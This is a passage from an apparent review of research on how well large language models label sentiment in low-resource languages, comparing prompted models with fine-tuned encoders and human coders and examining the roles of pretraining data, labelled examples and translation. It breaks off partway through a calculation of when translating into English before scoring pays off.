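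Scores can be just as hard to compare within one language. In *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025) tested five models from 2023 on 16,787 South African tweets about ten areas of government, such as policing and health. They gave the models the tweets in tables, one topic at a time, with a definition of each label. GPT-4 mislabelled 8.6% of the tweets in English, 7.0% of those in Sepedi and 7.3% of those in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana.

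GPT-5 is a far stronger model, but it did much worse on another set of Setswana tweets. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label 3,565 tweets for *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. GPT-5 mislabelled 42% of the test tweets when given no examples in the prompt and 37.5% when given some.

OpenAI's models surely did not get worse at Setswana between 2023 and 2025. The two teams collected tweets in different ways and probably drew the line between neutral and negative differently. The older results also look too good. Dolly 2, a modest open model from 2023, mislabelled only 11.8% of the Setswana tweets, close to GPT-3.5's 10.0%. A majority vote of all five models was wrong on only 0.5% of the whole collection. That is roughly the rate expected if the models made mistakes independently, but models usually mislabel the same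 difficult posts. The tweets were probably easy, or the reference labels were unusually close to what models produce. Either way, the older study is weak evidence that GPT-4 labelled Setswana better than English.

Similar oddities appear when one team builds all the datasets. In *SAINT*, Yimam, Belay and colleagues collected about 1,500 posts each in Amharic, English and German and nearly 1,900 in Hausa. The score is weighted F1, which gives common classes more weight than rare ones. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reached 80.9 in German, 76.9 in Amharic, 72.1 in English and 66.7 in Hausa. English came third, behind Amharic. The English posts all came from a study of opposition to vaccination, whereas the other three sets covered politics, religion and culture.

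### Prompted models against fine-tuned models

Most of these studies compare prompted models with encoders. These are language models, usually far smaller than a chatbot, that turn a text into a list of numbers. A final layer, trained on labelled examples, then converts the numbers into a class.

The 2025 version of *AfroBench* compared twelve large language models with AfroXLMR, a fine-tuned encoder adapted to African languages. Its sentiment data combined tweets from AfriSenti with film reviews from Nigeria. *On Limitations of LLM as Annotator for Low Resource Languages* (Jadhav, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 490 tweets in Marathi, an Indian language. The most recent study, *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026), tested five models on 479 sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists.

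The next table gives scores out of 100 for the best prompted model and the best fine-tuned model from each study. Some studies report accuracy and others some form of F1, so only the last column is comparable across studies, and only roughly.

| Language | Study | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African languages, average | *AfroBench* | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 68.3 | 72.1 | −3.8 |
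| Hausa | Yimam and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, 66.7 | 93.0 | −26.3 |
| Amharic | Yimam and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with examples, 79.8 | 90.8 | −11.0 |
| English | Yimam and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with examples, 72.7 | 69.9 | +2.8 |
| German | Yimam and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, 81.0 | 71.3 | +9.7 |
| Marathi | Jadhav and colleagues | GPT-4o with examples, 82 | 80 | +2 |
| Setswana | Abdulmumin and colleagues | GPT-5 with examples, 62.2 | 53.6 | +8.6 |
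| Nepali | Baral and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, 89.6 | 87.7 | +1.9 |

The *AfroBench* gap of about 4 points is much smaller than the 12 points that Rathje and colleagues found. Part of the improvement may be real, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are newer than GPT-4 Turbo. But the *AfroBench* figure uses the best of five prompts for each model and dataset. Averaged over all five, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 65.4 and GPT-4o 64.6, about 7 points behind the encoder. A researcher without labelled data cannot know which prompt is best, so the averages are the better guide to what a study would achieve. The film reviews also have only two classes, which makes them easier to classify than tweets with three.

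Jadhav and colleagues concluded that large language models were not yet reliable annotators for Marathi. Their abstract reports that GPT-4o scored 10.2 points below the fine-tuned models, but this is an average over six datasets, including hate speech and news topics. On the four-class hate speech task, GPT-4o trailed by 13 to 15 points. On sentiment, it scored 79 without examples and 82 with them, against 80 for the fine-tuned encoder. These scores are better evidence about sentiment than the average, but the test had only 490 tweets, so a two-point difference could easily be chance.

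The largest gap in the table is in Hausa, and it probably overstates how badly language models read the language. Yimam and colleagues employed one trained annotator per language, with co-authors checking the work, so they could not report agreement between coders. An encoder trained on one person's labels learns that person's habits, including arbitrary ones, and scores higher for reproducing them on the test set. An encoder first trained on German text reached 87.7 in Hausa after training on fewer than 1,200 labelled Hausa comments. It probably understood little Hausa and predicted most of the labels from a few frequent words or other surface patterns. The prompted models were also small or open, from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3-32B, so the test gives no direct evidence about the strongest systems.

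The Setswana result points the other way, but it is also uncertain. The encoders had only about 2,800 tweets to train on, and the test set held about 345. With so few test tweets, chance alone could shift accuracy by 5 points in either direction. Worked examples raised GPT-5's macro-F1 by over 5 points, while Google's Gemini 3 stayed at 57. Abdulmumin and colleagues ran each prompt once and warn that other wordings might give different results. Both prompted models seem to have been at least as good as the encoders, but how far GPT-5 led is uncertain.

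In Nepali, Claude Opus 5.5 (89.6), Gemini 3.8 Flash (89.1) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (88.2) scored slightly higher than the best encoder, NepBERTa (87.7), but none of the differences was statistically significant. On a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, only Claude Opus 5.5 had a clear advantage, scoring 83.8 against 73.4 for the best encoder when either of two neighbouring labels counted as correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with 78.6, but its lead over NepBERTa was not significant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (70.5) scored below the best encoders. The encoders were trained on few clear examples at the extremes, including only 14 sentences that both annotators labelled strongly negative.

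NEPSEE also shows that a wide gap between a prompted model and a fine-tuned encoder, in either direction, may reflect a badly prepared encoder. Nepali uses the Devanagari script, which writes many vowels as marks attached to a consonant. Baral and colleagues found that a popular software library, under its default settings, deleted about 45% of these combining marks before the text reached three of the Nepali encoders. One of them, NepBERTa, scored 79.3 with the default settings and 87.7 with the marks restored. A team that tested only NepBERTa and missed the problem would have reported a ten-point lead for Claude Opus 5.5. Another encoder, IndicBERTv2, did not have this problem and scored 86.7, so in this study the lead over the best encoder would still have been only about three points. Restoring the marks helped two of the three affected encoders but hurt the third, whose developers had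 trained it on text without them.

### Prompted models against people

Fine-tuned models are a demanding standard because they are trained to reproduce the labels of the particular coders who made the dataset. Social scientists usually want to know whether a large language model does about as well as another careful person would, and some recent studies allow a rough answer.

In Setswana, GPT-5 matched human coders less closely than they matched each other. The three coders chose from five labels, including "mixed" and "indeterminate", and their free-marginal kappa was 0.76. This means two coders gave the same label to about 81% of tweets, while GPT-5 at its best matched the majority label on 62.5%. The human figure may be somewhat inflated. Kappa was 0.98 when all three coders labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues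 attribute the difference to a shared working context and to tired coders who let tasks pile up near examinations. Coders who sat together and occasionally compared notes would produce the same pattern, though the study describes them as working independently. But even a kappa of 0.65 means agreement on 72% of tweets, well above GPT-5's best result.

The gap is smaller in Albanian. *From Monarchy to Democracy* (Qorrasi, Pernelle and Grezka), presented at the CORIA-TALN conference in 2026, compares GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with human coders on 1,000 political sentences from 1937–38 and 1,000 from 2024–25, most of them from parliamentary records. The older sentences predate standard Albanian and have many northern dialect forms. Two linguists and a historian, all native speakers, labelled every sentence and settled their disagreements by majority or discussion. The models labelled the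 same sentences with a one-line English prompt that didn't define the labels.

| Sentences | GPT-5 mini: accuracy (kappa) | Gemini 3 Flash: accuracy (kappa) | Kappa between pairs of coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937–38 | 75.4% (0.63) | 76.7% (0.65) | 0.76 to 0.86 |
| 2024–25 | 79.5% (0.69) | 77.9% (0.67) | 0.75 to 0.87 |

Both models agreed less well with the final labels than the coders agreed with each other. The old dialect lowered their scores surprisingly little, by 4 points for GPT-5 mini and about 1 for Gemini 3 Flash. In one sentence, a speaker complains that nothing great can be done on a budget of 400,000 to 500,000 gold francs. The coders labeled it negative, but both models labeled it neutral.

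Both models mislabelled the same 120 of the older sentences and the same 116 of the newer ones, compared with about 57 and 45 if their errors had been independent. When the researchers resubmitted these sentences three times, 57 to 71% of them (depending on the model and period) were mislabelled all three times, so repeating the prompt would not have corrected most of them.

The cause of these errors is less clear than their number. Qorrasi and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly when a sentence requires political or historical knowledge, but in their statistical analysis, such sentences were less likely to be among the errors. Misread negation was common among the older errors (20 cases, against 3 in a comparison group of correctly labelled sentences), but it was not a significant predictor in the analysis.

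Models seem to compare better with human coders on Nepali, but the benchmark was designed to contain clear-cut sentences. Two annotators independently labelled 5,614 sentences. Where both gave a sentiment label, they chose the same one of the three classes only 65.5% of the time, mostly because one used "neutral" much more often. The benchmark excludes the 1,704 sentences on which they differed, so the scores near 90 apply only to sentences on which both annotators agreed. Baral and colleagues say that scores on all the sentences would be lower.

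Claude Opus 5.5 matched the annotators on 89% of the sentences they agreed on, but it would match a single annotator less often on the full set. If it kept that 89% rate and always sided with one of the two annotators on the remaining sentences, it would match each of them, on average, on at most 0.655 × 0.89 + 0.345 × 0.5, or about 76% of all sentences. That upper limit is higher than the 65.5% on which the two annotators matched each other. The model could therefore be as good as either annotator on the full set, but the published results are not enough to tell.

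For more widely used languages, the best recent evidence comes from financial tweets. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026), three coders labelled 2,700 tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish by whether the writer expected the market to do well or badly. GPT-5's agreement with the coders' majority label was 0.80, while agreement between the coders was 0.67 to 0.71. The paper describes the result as consistent across the four languages. The comparison slightly favours the model because a majority label varies less than one person's label. The task was also easier than usual because it had no neutral class. Even so, GPT-5 agreed with the coders about as well as one would expect of another careful human coder.

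### How far validation lags behind the models

Almost every test described above used a model that its developer had already replaced or would soon replace. Rathje and colleagues note that GPT-4o was already available when they published their results in August 2024. The South African study, published in 2025, used models from 2023. The newest model that Yimam and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025, according to the model list in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar. The Setswana and Albanian studies, both from 2026, used models from 2025.

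Even a study that tests a new model promptly can be out of date within months. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (June 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort product reviews into positive and negative. The team collected its labels in February, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By mid-June, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, according to the dates in *M-GATE*.

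NEPSEE is the exception. Baral and colleagues collected their labels on 1 and 2 October 2026, published the same month, and included Claude Opus 5.5. But they tested no OpenAI model, and none of the sentiment tests described here includes GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026 according to *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing models on two languages of Namibia. For African languages, the newest models tested are GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were about a year old by December 2026.

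Because of the delay, the published gaps are probably larger than those of current models, since scores in the African languages have mostly risen with each generation. But a newer model won't necessarily do better on a given dataset. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, F1 fell from 0.685 to 0.615 on English tweets while it rose in most African languages.

### The gap at the end of 2026

For English, German and other languages with a lot of text online, a good prompted model does about as well as a fine-tuned encoder or another human coder, and sometimes better. The evidence is weakest for languages such as Japanese and Spanish, where it comes from the easier two-class task on financial tweets.

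Models handle Marathi, Nepali and Albanian fairly well, although these languages have less training text. In Marathi and Nepali, prompted models performed about as well as fine-tuned encoders. In Albanian, they beat a simple trained classifier by about 20 points but did not reach the level of agreement between experts. The best models tested in Albanian were the small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so a full-sized model might come closer.

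The largest shortfalls are still in African languages, where results also vary most from study to study. In Setswana, GPT-5 did better than encoders but clearly worse than native speakers. In Hausa and Amharic, cheap models were far behind encoders, though the datasets favoured the encoders. No published study has tested any of the newest models on sentiment in an African language, so nobody knows how much of the gap remains for them.

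*AfroBench* is one of the few papers that directly compare English with African languages, but not on sentiment. The closest task it compares is sorting sentences by topic, such as sports or health, using the same kind of test in English and 14 African languages.

| Model | English | African languages, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 61.9 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 89.3 | 66.6 | 22.7 |
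| Gemma 3 27B | 87.3 | 74.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 83.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |

All five models scored nearly the same in English and differed noticeably only in the African languages. The gap between English and the African languages was much wider on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where GPT-4.1 scored 88.5 in English and 67.5 in the African languages.

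The choice of model also matters more for sentiment in some languages than in others. Among the five models that Yimam and colleagues prompted without examples, the best and worst were 6 points apart in German, 20 in English, 26 in Hausa and 33 in Amharic. Qwen3-32B scored 75.3 in German, not far behind the best models, but only 43.8 in Amharic, where GPT-4o-mini scored 76.9. In Nepali, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 79.0, 8 points below the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 11 below Claude Opus 5.5. A researcher who chooses a cheap or private model because it did well on German posts may therefore get far worse labels for Amharic posts, and would need Amharic reference labels to find out.

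## How much does the amount of training data in a language affect the labels?

Models often label sentiment worst in the languages with the least text on the web, but this pattern alone does not show how much the shortage of text matters, because these languages also tend to have few labelled texts, and some have scripts that tokenizers break into many pieces. Researchers could isolate the effect by training one model several times with different amounts of Hausa text and comparing its labels for the same tweets. That would be extremely expensive with a leading model, so they instead compare languages within a single model, train small models from scratch, or give existing models extra text or labelled examples.

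### Comparing thirty languages

In *small Models, BIG Impact*, Gurgurov, Vykopal and colleagues (2025) tested two older multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, in 30 languages, from Danish and Greek to Tibetan and Yoruba. They trained each encoder on labelled texts in each language to tell positive from negative, then measured its F1 on other texts. The correlation between F1 and the amount of pretraining text in the language was 0.45 for mBERT and 0.36 for XLM-R, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 20% of the variation in F1 for mBERT and 13% for XLM-R. Only the mBERT correlation was statistically significant.

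The reported p-values are consistent with samples of 24 and 27 languages, the numbers of tested languages in each encoder's pretraining data. The correlations therefore seem to leave out the languages with no pretraining text, where the largest losses occur. XLM-R had an average F1 of 87.5 on the 27 tested languages in its pretraining data and 60.7 on the three that were missing (Maltese, Tibetan and Yoruba).

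Other differences between the languages could create or hide a relationship between training data and label accuracy. The sentiment datasets came from different sources and differed in difficulty. XLM-R scored 91.4 in Bulgarian but 71.0 in Macedonian, a closely related language in a similar script. On a topic test that uses the same sentences in every language, it scored 86.6 and 86.5. The 20-point gap in sentiment therefore probably comes from the datasets. The nearly equal topic scores also suggest that a language can benefit from text in related languages, because XLM-R was trained on much less Macedonian than Bulgarian.

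Fine-tuning on labelled examples can also hide a lack of pretraining text. mBERT had no Tibetan in its pretraining data and scored 12.6 on the Tibetan topic test, about what random guessing among seven topics would achieve. Yet it scored 79.4 on Tibetan sentiment. It may have learned a few character sequences that signal sentiment from the labelled texts, or one of the two classes may have been more common than the other. A good sentiment score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the language.

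Comparing XLM-R and mBERT on the same texts removes the differences between datasets. Sinhala, Amharic, Uyghur and Kurdish were in XLM-R's pretraining data but not in mBERT's. XLM-R's average sentiment score in these four languages was 89.3, compared with 70.4 for mBERT, a lead of 19 points. In the 23 languages in both models' pretraining data, XLM-R led by only about 5 points, so including a language in pretraining seems to have added roughly 14 points. Some of this gain comes from vocabulary rather than the amount of text, because mBERT's vocabulary does not cover Sinhala or Amharic and the model replaces words in these languages with a marker for unknown text.

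### Changing the mix in pretraining

Experiments that control the pretraining text can separate the effect of its amount from the effects of other differences between languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on text in 30 languages, varying the share of English from 0% to 100%.

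In one series of 1.1-billion-parameter models, the training data stayed at 100 billion tokens, so adding English meant removing text in other languages. The models predicted unseen text in those languages about equally well until English reached roughly 40% of the data, and then did worse. In another series, the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English until it made up 60% of 225 billion tokens. The models predicted text in the other languages almost as well as they did without any English.

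This suggests that the amount of text in a language matters more than its share of the pretraining text. Crawl shares like those given earlier for Hindi and Yoruba are therefore useful mainly as a stand-in for amounts. A developer who trains on ten times as much text with the same mix of languages also trains on ten times as much Yoruba, which may be one reason newer models have done better in African languages.

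Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, worked on a far smaller scale, training models with about 110 million parameters on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in English, Dutch and Chinese. Their study is part of BabyLM, a research challenge to train language models on limited amounts of text. One mix divided the text equally among the three languages, and the others gave one language 50% to 90% of it.

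A language's share of the pretraining text accounted for 50 to 52% of the variance in its zero-shot scores. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on labelled examples, the share accounted for 37% in English and Dutch and only 14% in Chinese. Like the Tibetan result, this suggests that labelled examples can partly make up for missing pretraining text. A prompted model, which gets few or no labelled examples, may therefore depend more on pretraining than the encoders that Gurgurov and colleagues tested.

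The order of the training text also affected the scores. Hwang and colleagues trained some models on the dominant language alone before adding the others, and in all 15 comparisons these models did worse than models trained on the same text shuffled together. With 80% English, the difference averaged 3.3 points across the three languages, whereas the best mix beat the equal division by only 0.4 points. Foroutan and colleagues also introduced languages in stages, with a 3-billion-parameter model, and found no lasting effect on the languages other than English. Hwang and colleagues trained each version once and built a new tokenizer for every mix, so chance or the tokenizer could explain some of their smaller differences.

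Neither experiment tested sentiment. They covered skills such as reading comprehension, everyday reasoning, exam questions and, in the BabyLM study, grammar and topic classification. Labeling sentiment may take less knowledge of a language than these tasks, because a few common words are often enough to determine the label, but handling sarcasm and negation may take just as much.

### Giving a trained model more text

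Researchers can also continue pretraining an existing model on new text in one or more languages. Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, used this method to make AfroXLMR, the encoder that outscored the language models in *AfroBench*. He continued XLM-R's pretraining on text in English, French, Arabic and 17 African languages, nine of which were not in XLM-R's original training data.

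Gurgurov and colleagues tested this directly on sentiment. They trained mBERT and XLM-R further on up to one gigabyte of web text in each of the 30 languages, then on the labelled sentiment texts as before. In some versions they updated the whole encoder, and in others they froze it and trained small added modules called adapters. The table gives the F1 of XLM-R before and after they updated the whole encoder.

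| Language | In XLM-R's original pretraining? | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | No | 55.6 | 70.4 |
| Yoruba | No | 74.7 | 79.0 |
| Swahili | Yes | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| Kurdish | Yes | 89.4 | 95.3 |
| Amharic | Yes | 86.2 | 87.5 |
| Greek | Yes | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Danish | Yes | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Average of 3 languages | No | 60.7 | 68.2 |
| Average of 27 languages | Yes | 87.5 | 88.6 |

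The extra text helped most in languages where XLM-R had little or no pretraining text. Across the tasks tested, the benefit faded for languages with more than about 20 gigabytes. Larger amounts of new text might still help those languages, because one gigabyte increases their pretraining text by at most 5%, and much of it may have duplicated pages already included.

Results for individual languages are less dependable than the averages. In Swahili, mBERT's score fell from 57.7 to 54.6 when the researchers updated the whole encoder, but rose to 69.6 with one kind of adapter.

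Extra text also helped LLaMA 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model much closer in design to a chatbot. In five low-resource languages, its average sentiment score rose from 58.8 to 68.7 when the researchers added adapters trained on web text, but this was still well below the 83.4 that XLM-R reached with the same treatment. Both models learned from labelled examples, so the result may not apply to a prompted model.

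Adelani concluded that the quality of training text matters as well as the amount. He found that published word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) for Twi and Yoruba were poor because the text behind them was scarce or badly cleaned, and he trained new ones on carefully selected text. The file size of a language's training data can therefore overstate how much of it is useful.

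### Adding labelled examples

*Learning the Topic, Not the Language* (Nasuto, Iacus and colleagues, 2026) links pretraining data with labelled data. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 3B, a small open model, on tweets about immigration that people had labelled, to get a classifier cheap enough to label ten billion tweets in many languages.

The task was stance, not sentiment. Coders first decided whether a tweet was about immigration at all. If it was, they labelled it as for immigration, against it or neutral. The researchers then trained four versions of the model:

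- an English version, on 1,125 tweets;
- a Spanish version, on 750 tweets;
- an English–Spanish version, on the 1,875 tweets of both;
- a multilingual version, on those 1,875 tweets and 75 more in each of ten other languages, or 2,625 in all.

Korean was kept out of all four training sets. The next table gives F1 for three of the versions on tweets held out of training. The table's figures for each language's share of training data are from LLaMA 2, an earlier Meta model, because Meta has not published a breakdown by language for LLaMA 3.

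| Language | Share of LLaMA 2's training text | Test tweets | English version | English–Spanish version | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 375 | 0.691 | 0.732 | 0.684 |
| German | 0.17% | 25 | 0.269 | 0.518 | 0.372 |
| French | 0.16% | 125 | 0.683 | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 250 | 0.714 | 0.779 | 0.791 |
| Italian | 0.11% | 125 | 0.458 | 0.532 | 0.595 |
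| Polish | 0.09% | 25 | 0.546 | 0.500 | 0.630 |
| Portuguese | 0.09% | 125 | 0.802 | 0.783 | 0.853 |
| Korean | 0.06% | 70 | 0.922 | 0.901 | 0.912 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 25 | 0.859 | 0.899 | 0.958 |
| Hungarian | 0.03% | 25 | 0.654 | 0.496 | 0.702 |
| Turkish | under 0.005% | 425 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.700 |
| Arabic | under 0.005% | 225 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Hindi | under 0.005% | 25 | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.718 |

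#### Accuracy and training share

Nasuto and colleagues report that accuracy was higher in languages with larger training shares, especially for the versions trained on one or two languages. But in the table, training share and the English version's F1 are negatively correlated across the twelve languages other than English. The correlation is about −0.56, counting unlisted shares as zero, or about −0.35 without German, which had only 25 test tweets.

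The two results differ partly because the researchers left tweets unrelated to immigration out of their accuracy analysis. These tweets were much easier to label, and their share varied by language. In Korean they were so common that the model's F1 of about 0.9 is weak evidence of how well it judged Korean opinions. Leaving them out was therefore reasonable, but the reported relationship holds only for tweets about immigration.

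The shares are also uncertain. LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 had similar proportions of non-English training text (about 10% and 8%), but the mix of languages may have changed. German had the largest share after English in LLaMA 2, at only 0.17%, so small changes in Meta's choice of data could reorder the languages. LLaMA 3 was also trained on about ten times as many tokens as LLaMA 2.

#### The gain from 75 tweets

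In the accuracy analysis, the multilingual version did about equally well in languages with larger and smaller shares of the training data. Nasuto and colleagues attribute this to the labelled tweets and conclude that as few as 75 in a language can bring clear gains. But the only exclusions they list for that analysis are English and unrelated tweets, so the accuracy figures may include tweets that the multilingual version had seen in training. In Hungarian, that would be 75 of the 100 available.

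The test scores don't have this problem, and they give the claim some support. In Turkish, which has by far the most test tweets of the ten added languages, the multilingual version had an F1 of 0.700 and the English–Spanish version 0.544. The multilingual version had 40% more training data, which could help by itself. But adding 750 Spanish tweets to the English ones had lowered the Turkish score from 0.630 to 0.544, so a larger training set was not enough to raise it. The gain came from the tweets in Turkish and nine other languages, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of the 75 Turkish tweets from that of the other 675.

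The gains in other languages were smaller or less certain. F1 rose by 7 points in Portuguese, 6 in Italian and 2 in French, with 125 test tweets each, and by less than 1 in Arabic. It fell by 15 points in German, but the German test set had 25 tweets, so each tweet is 4% of the sample. On the pooled set of 875 test tweets, most of them English or Spanish, the multilingual version scored 0.695 and the English–Spanish version 0.686.

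Nasuto and colleagues contrast the 75 tweets, about 3,000 tokens, with the 15.6 trillion tokens of LLaMA 3's pretraining. The gain is less astonishing than this contrast makes it look. A few thousand tokens are too few to teach a model Turkish, so the model must already have known a good deal of it. The tweets can teach it how Turkish tweets tend to express support for or opposition to immigration, and where the coders drew the line between neutral and the other labels.

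The English–Spanish version was best at recognising tweets unrelated to immigration, even in languages absent from its fine-tuning data, while the multilingual version was better at identifying which side a tweet took. Nasuto and colleagues infer that knowledge of a topic transfers easily between languages, but that judging attitudes benefits from examples in each language. Stance is similar to sentiment, but these results may not hold for sentiment.

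#### The loss from translated tweets

The researchers also translated 1,100 non-English tweets into English and had the English version label the translations. They then estimated how different factors changed the odds of a correct label (the chance of a correct label divided by the chance of a wrong one). Even for translations that people had rated good, the coefficient was −0.381 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by 0.68. That would lower a 70% chance of a correct label to about 61%.

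The loss from translation is smaller in Nasuto and colleagues' more detailed calculations. Only the English version labelled translations, and it was relatively weak in other languages. The calculation behind −0.381 does not let a version's strength vary by language, so it counts part of that weakness as a translation loss. When they let strength vary, the coefficient shrank to about −0.18. The 70% chance would then fall to about 66%.

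The translator, a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters that was compressed to save memory, was also weak by current standards. The researchers chose it because larger models would have been too expensive for ten billion tweets. The result is therefore evidence against translating with a small model, not against translation in general. Tweets whose translations people had rated bad showed no significant loss, probably because there were few of them.

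Nasuto and colleagues do not state whether the coders read the original tweets or English translations. If they read the originals, their labels could reflect irony or slang that the translations lost, which would explain why the model did worse on the translations. If they read translations, the labels would fit the translated wording, which should have helped the model on the translations. Its worse performance would then be more likely to come from the difference between machine-translated English and the ordinary tweets the researchers used to train the English version.

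### Why examples in English help with other languages

The English version had learned the task only from English tweets, yet its F1 was 0.714 on Spanish tweets and 0.691 on English ones. The Spanish tweets may have been easier, but the model clearly applied much of what it had learned in English to Spanish.

One reason is that a multilingual model represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever their language. The model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers. If "I hate this" has nearly the same numbers in Spanish and English, a rule learned from the English sentence will also work for the Spanish one. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured this similarity, called alignment, in 44 languages and three families of open models. One of their measures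 compares a sentence's numbers with those of many English sentences. Alignment is good if the closest match is usually the correct translation.

Languages that were better aligned with English had higher scores on topic classification and reading comprehension. For topic classification, the correlations ranged from 0.68 for one version of Gemma 3 to 0.97 for one version of Ministral 3. These are the best results from 27 ways of measuring alignment, so they are probably somewhat too high. They also don't show that alignment causes the higher scores, since more training text in a language probably improves both. Al Ali and colleagues did not test sentiment.

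Models trained mostly on English may process a Turkish post partly through English-like representations, even without a separate translation step. Al Ali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers had LLaMA 2 translate words between two non-English languages and often found the English word when they decoded the model's intermediate calculations. Al Ali and colleagues also found in their own translation tests that a language's alignment with English predicted translation quality at least as well as the alignment between the two languages involved.

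Related languages help as well. In pretraining experiments, Foroutan and colleagues compared English and Russian as the main language in a mix with smaller Slavic languages. The two worked about equally well when the main language made up no more than half of the text. When it made up 60% or more, leaving little text in the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better. A mix with both was the best. So a model with very little Belarusian text probably benefits from Russian, but this wouldn't help a language without large relatives. Adelani also found that adding English, French and Arabic when he adapted XLM-R improved transfer from those languages to African ones.

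Finally, models trained on "English" text have usually read other languages too. Spanish made up only 0.13% of LLaMA 2's training text, but that is about 2 billion of roughly 1.5 trillion tokens. Even a language just below the 0.005% cutoff for Meta's list of languages could have had up to 75 million tokens. Some foreign text is also missed, since a language detector that gives each page a single label won't count a Turkish quotation on an English page. Transfer from English can therefore look stronger than it is, because the model may have learned much of the other language directly.

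### Steep at first, then flatter

Scores seem to rise steeply with the amount of pretraining text among languages that have little of it, and more slowly among those that have more. The correlations calculated by Gurgurov and colleagues support this. The Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation uses only their order, so it can be high when scores rise quickly and then level off. For XLM-R on the topic test, the Pearson correlation was only 0.28, but the Spearman correlation was 0.82. For sentiment the figures were 0.36 and 0.47, which suggests a similar curve with much more scatter, as one would expect from datasets of unequal difficulty.

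By the MADLAD figures given earlier, many African languages are in the range where more text helps a lot. Even Swahili has only 2.4 gigabytes in MADLAD, and the benefit of extra text for XLM-R didn't fade until about 20 gigabytes. A gigabyte of clean Hausa text would probably improve Hausa labels far more than another gigabyte of Greek would improve Greek ones. This comparison is rough because MADLAD and XLM-R's training data are different collections.

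Where the curve flattens also depends on the model and the task. On the topic test in *AfroBench*, GPT-4.1 had a far smaller gap between English and the African languages than Llama 3.1 70B, although both developers had little web text in those languages to use. But on the harder inference test, GPT-4.1's gap was wide. None of these studies measures the curve for sentiment labels from a prompted model, so the encoder evidence is the nearest substitute.

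Even with such a curve, a language's share of the training data would be a poor guide to label quality in a particular study. Swahili has about seven times Yoruba's share of the July 2026 crawl, yet GPT-4 Turbo scored 12 points lower on the Swahili tweets in AfriSenti than on the Yoruba ones. Differences between the two sets of tweets probably outweighed any advantage the extra Swahili text gave the model.

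## Is it better to translate a text into English before scoring it?

Whether translating a text into English first gives better sentiment labels depends on the language, the translation system and the model that assigns the labels. Large language models are trained on far more English than any other language, so a researcher with a million Hausa tweets might machine-translate them to let the model score text in its strongest language. But translation can lose the sentiment, and translation systems are also weakest in languages with little text on the web.

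### Which parts of the prompt to translate

A labelling prompt can contain an instruction, worked examples, the text and a list of allowed answers, and a researcher can translate any of them. The table shows the main arrangements for a Hausa tweet.

| Arrangement | Instruction | Text | Program that must understand Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, all in Hausa | Hausa | Hausa | Labelling model |
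| Direct scoring, English instruction | English | Hausa | Labelling model |
| Translate-then-score | English | English translation | Translator |
| Translation within the answer | English | Hausa, which the model puts into English before labelling | Labelling model |

The prompt shown earlier for the tweet to Aunt Rahma follows the second arrangement.

Translating text into English before scoring it is an older practice than using large language models. For *Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2018), researchers trained a neural network on English reviews, used Google's translation service to turn Spanish, Turkish, Dutch and Russian restaurant reviews into English, and had the network classify them as positive or negative. The Turkish reviews had to be translated because the network could not process Turkish. Translation is now useful only if it gives more accurate scores than direct scoring,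 since current language models can process at least some Turkish.

### The break-even point

If a model labels 80% of English texts correctly, it should also be right on about 80% of translations that keep the original sentiment. When the translation changes the sentiment, the model gives the right label only if its own mistake happens to undo the translator's. If a positive text becomes neutral, the model will label it positive about 10% of the time, assuming its 20% of errors are split evenly between positive and negative. If a neutral text becomes positive, the chance that the model labels it neutral is closer to 20%, because most of its mistakes on positive texts are "neutral". A middle value for the two cases is 15%.

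Let t be the share of texts whose sentiment survives translation. The accuracy of translate-then-score is then

0.80t + 0.15(1 − t) = 0.15 + 0.65t

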